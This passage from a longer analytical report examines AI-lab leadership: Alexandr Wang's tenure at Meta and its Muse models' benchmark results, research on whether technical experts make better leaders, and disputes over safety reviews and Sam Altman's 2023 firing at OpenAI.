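Both versions could be partly true. If Zuckerberg had lost faith in Wang's technical ability, it would have been strange to take data away from him, since that was what he knew best. A struggle over resources explains the move better, as does a wish to have a large engineering operation run by someone used to running one. Meta released Avocado in April as Muse Spark, and the Financial Express credits Wang with overseeing its creation and launch, which is hard to reconcile with the report that he had lost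 Avocado.

Wang reportedly complained too, telling colleagues that Zuckerberg's tight control of the AI work was suffocating and slowed the team down. If so, Wang did not make all the decisions in this period, which makes it harder to judge him by their results.

### How good are the models?

Muse Spark was the new organisation's first model, and Meta did not release its weights. New versions followed quickly. The fourth, Muse Spark 1.3, appeared on 2 September 2026 and scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Only two models, both from Anthropic, scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). At the time, only Meta's partners had access to the version that earned this score.

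In October Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Outside developers could use only Muse Wonder, the weaker of the two. Its score on the index fell from 52 that month to 44 in November because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, as it had done in September.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test that leading models had mastered, added harder office work, and gave more weight to tests whose questions developers can't see in advance. In a larger revision on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added new coding and science tests, so 60% of its index now relies on private questions or answers. Scores can be meaningfully compared only within the same version of the index.

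| When | Meta's model | Score | Position on that version of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 2 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Muse Wonder | 52 | 6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | 44 | 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 21 behind the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2 |

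The October scores are from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Muse Wonder's November score is from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 is from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Muse Wonder fell further behind Claude Opus 5.5 when the index changed, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 5 points behind Opus to 1. This doesn't establish that Meta had again prepared its model for the public tests, as it did with Llama 4. The revision changed the subjects tested as well as how secret the tests were, so a model that is weak at long coding or science tasks would lose ground even if nobody had gamed the old tests.

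Ordinary users rate Muse Wonder higher than Meta's earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3. On Arena, the site involved in the Llama 4 dispute, Muse Wonder ranked third on 16 November with a rating of 1511, while Muse Spark 1.3 ranked tenth with 1497, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The comparison is fair because both ratings are from the same list. The improvement is real but small. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 14-point lead means users would prefer the newer model's answer about 52% of the time.

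Muse Wonder ranked fourth on the list that IT之家 reported on 30 November, tied with a new Google model and 15 points behind the leader, another Google model. On a separate Arena list for building web pages, Meta's best model ranked eighth in mid-November. It was more than 100 points behind Anthropic's best model, which means it would lose about two in three comparisons between them.

Meta also did well with a cheap model, Muse Ember, which it released in November. The model matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index at about a third of the cost per task. It beat Haiku on one set of coding tasks and did worse on another.

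By the start of December 2026, Meta had models that people liked using and that cost little to run, but it was well behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the hardest work. This was still a great improvement on Llama 4. The Muse app, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its users, launched in the United States on 8 September and had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. If the New York Times described the dispute correctly, Wang wanted to catch up at the frontier first, but Meta has come closer to what Cox and Bosworth wanted.

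### Who left?

LeCun predicted that people would leave, and they did. But he gave no number or date, and some departures were almost certain because rivals offer researchers enormous sums. The departures would be evidence against Wang only if they were unusually numerous or if the people leaving gave his leadership as the reason.

Meta was losing researchers before Wang arrived. In June 2025, Goldman described a year of departures, including Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR, and Boris Cherny, an engineer who went to Anthropic and created its coding tool, Claude Code. eWEEK reported that at least eight important employees left Meta Superintelligence Labs within two months of its launch, and two of them returned directly to OpenAI. That is a bad start for a team built on the idea that a few exceptional people matter most. These people left before LeCun made his prediction, so he was partly describing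 what had already happened. eWEEK also quotes a retention rate of 64% for Meta's AI staff, against 78% at Google DeepMind, but it doesn't say what period this covers, so the figure can't be used to compare Meta before and after Wang's arrival.

The best-known person to leave later is Andrew Tulloch, one of the industry's most highly paid researchers, who had worked in the laboratory that Wang built. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he waited to leave until Meta had launched Muse, but the story relies on a single anonymous source, a person briefed on the matter. His reason for leaving is unclear. Someone openly rebelling against his boss would be less likely to stay for the launch, though he may have had other reasons to wait.

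Google lost all three of Gemini's technical co-leaders in 2026 even though accomplished researchers were in charge, so putting researchers in charge evidently doesn't prevent this kind of loss.

Discontent at Meta went beyond the AI researchers. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argued in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026) that since about April the leadership had been wrecking an engineering culture that had worked for two decades. This may turn out to be a harm of the AI push that no model ranking measures, but it involves decisions across the whole company, and there is no good way to tell how much of it Wang caused.

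Wang was still leading Meta Superintelligence Labs in late November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he wrote on X then that he and Zuckerberg had delayed the launch of Muse "for months" to make safety a priority. A willingness to delay an important product would be a good sign in a technical decision-maker, and test scores can't reveal it. But this is Wang's own account, and outsiders can't tell whether he pushed for the delay or merely accepted it.

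### How much of this was Wang?

Meta changed almost everything at once. It expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. It trained the Muse Wonder models at a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It hired some of its rivals' best researchers and built a core model team of perhaps 100 people around them. Any competent leader with these advantages would probably have improved on Llama 4, which was also an unusually low starting point.

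Wang can claim some credit for attracting the researchers, since Zuckerberg hired him partly for that purpose, but Meta also offered them extraordinary pay. Mike Volpi told Globes that Zuckerberg and Wang deserved great credit for making the plan work, but as a member of Scale's board he is hardly neutral. To isolate Wang's contribution, we would need to know how a respected researcher would have done with the same money and colleagues, and we don't. Statistical studies of leaders in other fields address this problem by comparing many organisations, but here we have only one case.

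Muse Wonder ranked near the top of Arena's list, which rules out the strongest version of LeCun's objection, that a developer can't build competitive models with a non-researcher as its chief AI officer. Meta might still have done better, or spent less, under someone else.

### The argument for delegation

One explanation for Meta's recovery is that Wang didn't need to be a researcher because Zhao was one. A chief AI officer spends much of the job recruiting people, dividing up computing power, settling quarrels between teams and keeping the chief executive's support, and a doctorate is poor preparation for most of that. Zhao can judge which experimental results to trust and whether a training run is going wrong. A researcher in Wang's post might do worse, by interfering in Zhao's experiments or by favouring the methods on which he had built his own reputation.

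Delegation also takes some technical judgement, which weakens this argument. Somebody has to recognise a strong chief scientist. When Zhao disagrees with other senior researchers about a training run, the dispute may go to Wang, who might side with whoever sounds more confident. If Wang always sides with Zhao, nobody above Zhao is really checking Zhao's work. Wang's knowledge of data would help him in some of these disputes but not all.

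Zuckerberg, Wang's boss, isn't an AI researcher either. At the end of 2025, by his own account, he was about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models, and he asked, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times that winter to tell him that the model had to be good. Neither Zuckerberg nor Li had a research background, and they were relying on Wang, who had none either, for a technical judgment. Wang could give an informed answer only if Zhao and his colleagues had told him the truth and he had understood it. The plan seems to have worked, at least in part, but we can't judge from one good outcome how reliable that chain is.

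The most direct evidence against delegation would be a record of Wang overruling Zhao on a technical question, against most researchers' advice, followed by the failure they had warned him about. It would also count against delegation if several former employees independently said that they had raised a problem with a model and Wang hadn't understood it, or if Meta took longer than its rivals to notice a mistaken programme decision. Google is a low standard for that comparison because it apparently responded slowly on coding, even with researchers in charge.

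If Zhao, the chief scientist, left and Meta's models then fell behind while Wang and the budget remained, that would suggest that Zhao had been supplying the judgement. Delegation would have worked, but only for as long as Meta could keep him, and Wang would have to choose his replacement.

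## Do technical experts make better leaders?

Meta is only one case. Researchers in other fields have compared dozens or hundreds of leaders, some of whom had once done the work they oversaw. Most of these comparisons favour the experts. But organisations don't choose their leaders at random, so those led by experts may do well largely for other reasons.

### Hospitals and the selection problem

Some hospitals have a doctor as chief executive and others a professional manager. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) compared the two using quality scores from the magazine US News & World Report. The study covered the top 100 American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) and counted any chief executive with a medical degree as a doctor.

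Doctors ran 33 of the top 50 cancer hospitals but only 18 of the next 50. In all three fields, hospitals run by doctors scored on average 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The pattern held when Goodall repeated the analysis using only hospitals that appeared on a single list, to check whether a few famous hospitals that do well at everything had produced the result.

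The main weakness is that Goodall looked at each hospital at only one point in time. Suppose 50 rich hospitals score 80 and 50 poor ones score 60, whoever runs them. Rich hospitals can recruit doctors as chief executives more easily, so doctors run 40 of the rich hospitals and 10 of the poor ones. Hospitals run by doctors would then average 76 and the others 64, even though having a doctor in charge made no difference to any hospital's score.

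| Chief executive | Rich hospitals (score 80) | Poor hospitals (score 60) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 40 | 10 | 76 |
| Manager | 10 | 40 | 64 |

Hospitals run by doctors average 12 points more than the others, even though replacing any of the hundred chief executives would not change any hospital's score. If doctors did add 2 points, the gap would be 14, and someone who saw only the averages couldn't tell that the doctors accounted for just 2 of them.

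Goodall acknowledged this problem. She adjusted for the number of beds, which made no difference, but a hospital can be rich or famous without being large. Fame matters because part of the magazine's score comes from a survey of doctors' opinions. She also argued that it is interesting that the best hospitals tend to choose doctors, since they have the widest choice of candidates. This is interesting, but it is only evidence of what their boards believe, and the boards could be following tradition.

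### What happens when the leader changes?

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by following the same organisation before and after a new leader arrives. In the example above, a rich hospital would still score 80 after a manager replaced the doctor who led it.

Professional basketball suits this method because coaches change often and their results are public. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) covers 68 head coaches in America's National Basketball Association (NBA) from the 1996–97 season to 2002–03. Sixteen had been all-stars, the players picked for the league's annual showcase game. Another 26 had played in the league without becoming all-stars, and 26 had never played in it.

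Teams coached by former all-stars won 53.3% of their games, those coached by other former players won 48.8%, and those coached by non-players won 44.5%. Some teams can afford better players, so Goodall and colleagues adjusted for each team's wage bill and, in some versions of the analysis, for lasting differences between teams. Depending on the version, having a former all-star as coach was associated with a winning rate 5.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher, or about five to nine more wins in a normal 82-game season.

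The timing also suggests that the coaches made a difference. Before the change of coach, teams that hired a former player had been winning 43% to 46% of their games, and teams that hired a non-player 42% to 45%. Under former players, the winning rate rose to 51% over the next three or four years. Under non-players, it slipped to 41% and then showed no clear trend. None of the coaches in the study who had never played in the NBA took his new team to the playoffs in his first year.

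Sixteen all-stars is a small group, and Goodall and colleagues did not model who becomes a coach. Most great players never do, and those who try it may be unusually suited to it. But a club might also hire a star only for his fame while requiring other candidates to prove they can coach. That would make stars as a group look like worse coaches than they are, yet they still did better.

Some appointments can also turn out badly even when the average result is good. Roberto (2017) listed several great players who struggled as coaches, including Magic Johnson, who won 5 of his 16 games in charge of the Los Angeles Lakers and then quit. A coach who never played in the NBA may still have spent years coaching college teams, so the comparison isn't really between experts and amateurs.

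Technology companies are a closer match for AI developers. *Inventor CEOs* (Islam and Zein, 2018) followed 543 large American high-tech companies from 1992 to 2008 and identified 150 chief executives who held at least one patent in their own name. Companies led by these inventors filed about 35% more patents in the following year than comparable companies with the same research spending. Other inventors also cited these companies' patents more often. Many inventor chief executives are also founders, but the pattern remained when Islam and Zein excluded founder-led companies.

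Inventive companies may prefer inventors as chief executives, just as rich hospitals may prefer doctors. So Islam and Zein looked for chief executives who had left for reasons unlikely to involve the company's research, such as illness or a retirement announced well in advance. They found 15 cases in which a non-inventor replaced an inventor, and matched them with 26 companies where one non-inventor replaced another. Patenting fell at the companies that lost an inventor and rose at the others.

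This is the best causal evidence in the study, but it depends on 15 departures. Even when a chief executive leaves because of illness, the board chooses the successor. A board that already planned to do less research might pick a non-inventor for that reason, and patenting would then have fallen whoever took over. Islam and Zein couldn't rule this out, but they did find that inventors were paid more, which suggests that inventors are scarce and that some boards may have wanted another but failed to find one.

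### The Peter principle

In a satirical 1969 book, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". In their account, a company keeps promoting people who are good at their jobs until they reach a post that needs skills they don't have. They then stop earning promotions and stay in that post.

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested a version of this idea on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American companies, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011. The study judged salespeople by the value of their sales and managers by how much their teams sold, after adjusting for how good the team members already were and how business was going at the company.

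Companies tended to promote their best salespeople, who then tended to be worse managers. In an earlier version of the paper, based on a slightly different sample, Benson, Li and Shue (2018) found that a worker with twice the sales was 14.3% more likely to be promoted. But among new managers, those who had sold twice as much before promotion had subordinates who each sold 7.5% less.

The way people are chosen for promotion can produce this pattern even if talent for selling doesn't make them bad at managing. A mediocre seller who wins promotion must have impressed somebody in another way, perhaps by being good with colleagues, while a star seller may have been promoted for sales alone. So the mediocre sellers who become managers will tend to be better at managing, even if the two talents are unrelated across the whole workforce.

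Benson and colleagues therefore concentrated on salespeople who narrowly got promoted because their company happened to be promoting a lot of staff that month. If companies required the same managerial promise of everyone, the top sellers in this group should have managed about as well as the mediocre ones. They did worse, so the companies had evidently accepted less managerial promise from top sellers.

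Sharing credit for sales with many colleagues was a better predictor of who would manage well, but companies did not consistently promote workers who had done so. Benson and colleagues estimated that managers would have been 30% better, as measured by what they added to their teams' sales, if companies had chosen them only for their promise as managers. One weakness is that companies don't assign managers to teams at random, but Benson and colleagues ran several checks and concluded that this didn't explain their results.

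Promoting the best salespeople was not necessarily a mistake. The hope of promotion makes the whole sales force work harder, and sales figures are harder to dispute than a boss's opinion of who would manage well. Companies whose managers led large teams gave less weight to sales and more to collaboration, as one would expect if they knew about the trade-off between rewarding sales and choosing good managers.

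These findings contradict the case for expert leaders less directly than they seem to. Everyone in the study came from sales, so it can't show how a manager who had never sold anything would have done. It addresses how much weight to give to being the best salesperson when choosing a manager.

The basketball result is harder to reconcile with it, because all-stars made better coaches than ordinary players did. One possible reason is that coaches spend much of their time teaching the skill they used to practise. Goodall and colleagues cite a count of 3,296 actions by Pat Summitt, one of the most successful college coaches, in which 48% were instruction. Another is that basketball clubs can reward good players with enormous salaries, so they don't need to offer them coaching jobs as a prize. A sales company does use the manager's job as a prize, which gives it a reason to hold its best salespeople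 to a lower standard when choosing managers.

AI developers have a reason to give top researchers leadership posts, since a senior title can help to attract them or keep them from leaving. A post given for that reason may go to someone who would have been more useful, and perhaps happier, running experiments.

### Why expertise might help or hurt

The most obvious advantage of expertise is that it helps leaders judge other people's claims. Islam and Zein found some support for this in company takeovers. Chief executives who were inventors were more likely to buy high-tech companies that outsiders found hard to value, and investors reacted better to these purchases than to similar ones by other chief executives. Investors can misjudge a deal, but they had no reason to flatter these chief executives.

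Experts may also set better standards. Goodall suggests that staff find leaders more credible if they have done the work themselves, and that such leaders give staff someone to imitate. Credibility could be especially useful in a research laboratory, where a chief scientist must sometimes tell talented researchers to abandon a project they love. Experts may also be more patient with failure. *Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation* (2019) reports that companies led by inventors had more highly cited patents but also more patents that nobody cited, as one would expect if their leaders let people try risky ideas.

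The third advantage is recruitment, since able people may prefer to work for someone whose work they admire. Goodall thinks this could be true of doctors. Recruitment probably doesn't fully explain the all-stars' advantage in basketball, which remained after she and her colleagues adjusted for the wage bill, though a famous coach might still attract better players for the same money. Non-experts can also recruit experts, as Alexandr Wang did at Meta.

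The same experience can make a leader too fond of one approach. Islam and Zein found that companies filed more patents in the technical fields where their chief executive had worked. When one of these chief executives left, patenting fell in those fields but hardly changed in the company's other fields. So these leaders seem to have steered their companies towards the fields they knew.

Whether that was good for the companies depends on what the patents were worth. In the 2018 draft, a leader's own fields had 22% more patents, each worth $549,000 more than the company's other patents. In a summary also called *Inventor CEOs*, Islam and Zein (2019) put the figures at 36% and $10.6 million. Both versions favour the inventors, but the estimated difference in value grew almost twentyfold between them, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

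Even a valuable patent doesn't prove that technical experts make better leaders, because the company might have found something better in a field its expert leader ignored. An outsider would have less pride at stake, but might not notice the better field either.

Experts may also be poor managers. Islam and Zein note that venture capitalists often replace technical founders with professional managers, and that an inventor may be bad at selling what the company makes. But *The value of managerial ability and general ability for inventor CEOs* (2021) describes as surprising its finding that companies led by inventors with more managerial ability produced less innovation. Perhaps good managers cut risky projects sooner, which may or may not be what a company needs.

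### What carries over to AI?

The experts in these studies had knowledge that lasted. Goodall and colleagues could predict a coach's results from how well he had played about 20 years earlier, because basketball had changed slowly enough for his knowledge to remain useful. In AI, the main methods can change within a year. Sundar Pichai praised Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new head, for research he did a decade ago. That research is good evidence that he was an excellent researcher, but it is not good evidence of how he would divide computing power between coding and chat in 2026.

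Islam and Zein's data tentatively suggest that recent experience matters more than older experience. About half of the inventors they studied kept filing patents while serving as chief executives, and the companies these inventors led did better on patents than those whose leaders had stopped. This remained true when Islam and Zein excluded patents that named the chief executive. The cause could run the other way, though, since it is easier to keep inventing at a company full of new ideas. If recent experience does matter more, an AI developer should care less about a candidate's most famous paper than about whether the candidate still reads experimental results closely.

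Some kinds of expertise go out of date faster than others. A researcher who left the laboratory three years ago may not know how the latest reinforcement learning runs work, but should still know that test questions can leak into the training data and that a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one. This general scepticism is probably what a technical decision-maker needs most, but that is a guess, because none of these studies separates it from knowledge of particular methods.

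The studies also measured success differently from how one would want to measure it at an AI developer. An organisation wants more wins, patents and sales, but a leader deciding whether to release a model sometimes has to give up sales by delaying it. Goodall's hospital study comes closest to a suitable measure, because its quality scores include how many patients die within 30 days of admission, but it is also the weakest on cause and effect. An inventor's ability to recognise a promising project might help them spot a dangerous capability, but it might equally make them keen to see the project launched.

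These studies also don't show which position needs an expert. Goodall and colleagues chose basketball partly because a coach works directly with a small team. The argument for expertise is strongest for whoever interprets the experiments and tests, and weaker for a chief AI officer who can delegate that work to a chief scientist.

A better study of AI developers would be hard to do. Islam and Zein began with 372 changes of chief executive and ended up with 15 that suited their test. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their leaders often leave because of a quarrel, a late model or a better offer, which are the kinds of departures Islam and Zein had to exclude.

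## What does rivalry between executives do to technical decisions?

Even an expert can judge only the evidence that colleagues share, and colleagues who are competing for power have reasons to withhold some of it. OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 is an unusually well-documented example, because several of its former leaders had to answer questions under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

Witnesses can be biased even when they testify under oath. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, now runs a competing developer, Thinking Machines Lab. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, has also founded a company, but he has reasons to favor OpenAI too. In October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Sam Altman had a stake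 in the case as a defendant.

### Who led research?

At least three people had some claim to lead OpenAI's research in 2023. Sutskever set its direction. Murati oversaw the engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report on her testimony. Jakub Pachocki had led the development of GPT-4. Such overlaps are common in large companies and do little harm if the chief executive makes clear who decides what.

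Sutskever testified that Altman told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". He had written at the time that Altman was setting Pachocki against him. Under questioning, he didn't explain what Altman had told each of them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had perceived this as lying, his own lawyer objected and he never answered. A chief executive who hasn't made up his mind can leave two people with different impressions without meaning to deceive either.

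Murati described the same habit in recorded testimony that the court heard on 6 May 2026. Altman worried her by "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he was "creating chaos", undermined her in her job and set executives against one another. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says she blamed Musk for the chaos. This is probably an error, because Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018, the year she joined. Even after the events of November 2023, she said, Altman kept postponing big decisions and telling people what he thought they wanted to hear.

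An older dispute shows how postponing a decision can worsen a rivalry. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever did not know Amodei's exact conditions but thought they were unfair, and he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Amodei eventually left and co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI leaders.

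When it is unclear who has the authority to make a technical decision, the decision can suffer even if nobody lies about a test result. Suppose two researchers each believe that they will choose the training method for the next model. Each recruits engineers and asks for computing power to try a method on small models. Each also has a reason to present the results favourably, because the results may be used to decide who gets the job as well as which method is better. The chief executive then receives two favourable reports and has little idea how much better each method looks in its report than it really is.

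No public testimony shows this happening to a particular OpenAI model. The dispute over research is therefore good evidence that people were confused about who was in charge, but not that they made a bad training decision. Its effects on release decisions are easier to trace.

### Two disputes about safety reviews

Around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine, so both companies made decisions about releasing the same technology.

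Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from this review. She answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Murati said she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer, and then sent the model to review. The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, because Sutskever complained at the time that Altman had lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on it.

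If Murati is right, the review went ahead only because she doubted what she had heard and knew whom to ask. A busier or more trusting executive might have released the model without the review.

Sutskever can't confirm her account, because he had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Two former executives have made the same allegation, but only one of them witnessed anything. Altman might also have misunderstood the legal advice, in which case his statement would have been wrong but not a lie.

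OpenAI's directors had their own reasons to doubt what Sam Altman told them about safety reviews. In winter 2022, he told them that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

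The other dispute was over Microsoft making a version of GPT-4 available in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Some accounts call this a release, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* calls it a test. A test usually reaches fewer people than a launch, but a review held afterwards is too late to protect any of them who are outside the two companies. Altman did not tell the directors what Microsoft had done, and how serious that omission was depends on how much he knew and when.

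Rivalry among OpenAI's executives doesn't explain the Indian case well, because Microsoft ran the test and had its own commercial reasons to hurry. But the case exposed the same weakness as the three enhancements, which was that the directors depended on Altman to tell them whether a review had taken place. If the Deployment Safety Board had sent each of its decisions directly to the directors, they could have caught the error about the enhancements at once, whether or not it was deliberate.

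Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so she had an obvious reason to side with him. But her account fits what Toner learned about the enhancements that same winter.

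### Sutskever's memo

By autumn 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The three independent directors were Toner, a researcher in AI policy; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he didn't think it was feasible until several other directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

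Sutskever discussed his concerns with the independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". That fear may have been reasonable, but it meant that Altman, who was best placed to answer the allegations, never saw them, even though much of the memo needed checking.

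| Allegation | Where Sutskever got it | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's view of the safety review | Murati, who supplied the screenshots | He did not speak to Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap | He did not speak to Lightcap |
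| The payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati supplied her written review of Altman | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | Sutskever was one of the two people involved | He knew at first hand what Altman had told him |

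In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to other people, including two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether they had done so and never discussed it with them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't approached the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

Murati had also expressed doubts about Altman to board members. The directors could easily have thought that two senior executives were confirming each other's stories, when much of what Sutskever sent them had come from her. She may have been right about all of it, but the 52 pages were still mostly one person's account. The board would have learned more from a few conversations with the people named in them than from another 52 pages.

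The memo also included material from ordinary reviews in a secret case for firing the chief executive. This material included Murati's written feedback and a disagreement about a safety review, which someone might have settled by asking Kwon. People who expect their reviews to be used this way will write less candidly. An engineer who would normally record a doubt about a model may leave it out if a rival could later present it as proof of incompetence. Rivals can also demand far more tests of each other's projects than of their own, so that a review looks rigorous but mainly causes delay. Both effects are plausible at a company where executives collect screenshots to use against one another, but none of the witnesses described either one at OpenAI.

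Alliances among the people involved also shifted. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, by Sutskever's recollection, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. The following month he and Toner both voted to fire Altman.

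### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as a director. Murati became interim chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley testified at the trial in 2026. According to Bloomberg, the former directors' stated reason was a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

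Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. When Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." When she tried to bring him back, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, probably Toner most of all. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Some of the complaints that led to the firing were about who would run research. Sutskever had wanted Altman to reject one researcher's demand to run it, and within about two days of the firing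 the directors were considering putting that researcher in charge of the whole company.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission of safely developing AI for everyone's benefit. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he didn't think this was such a case.

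The staff settled the matter. By Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the whole board resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that the signatories accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee the company and of giving no evidence for their allegations. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a later Bloomberg report. Altman returned five days after the board fired him.

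Most of the signatories could not have known whether the allegations were true, because Sutskever had sent the memo only to the independent directors. Their signatures show that they wanted Altman back, or at least wanted OpenAI to survive, and many may also have been thinking of their jobs and shares. The directors could legally dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make hundreds of engineers stay, and keeping their evidence secret gave those engineers little reason to side with them.

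In 2025 Sutskever said that the process had been "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". His own misjudgement supports this explanation. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the firing, even though he was chief scientist and had worked with them since the company began. His technical ability evidently did not help him with this kind of decision.

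Murati supplied much of the case against Altman and then helped to bring him back. Those actions could be consistent, since somebody can distrust a chief executive and still believe that sacking him without warning will wreck the company. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she feared its researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI. She reportedly also said that safety was not her main concern about Altman. Toner was less generous in her deposition, saying that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own choice would decide it.

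### Altman's answer, the law firm and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". When Musk's lawyer said McCauley had accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying, Altman answered that he was not aware of it in those words. He also called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported.

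These general denials don't settle what he told Murati about the safety review. To answer more fully, he would need to say whom he spoke to in the legal department and what that person advised.

Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, also testified in the company's favour. He said it had not been his experience that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety. Kolter knows the subject and has seen the company from the inside, but he joined after the events in dispute, so his experience is better evidence of how OpenAI behaved later.

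After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the underlying evidence. According to that summary, the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the former directors, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, but quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

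The criticism of the process matches what Sutskever later said under oath, which makes the criticism more credible. The finding about Altman's conduct is harder to assess because OpenAI commissioned the investigation and chose what to publish. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, who said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation's integrity.

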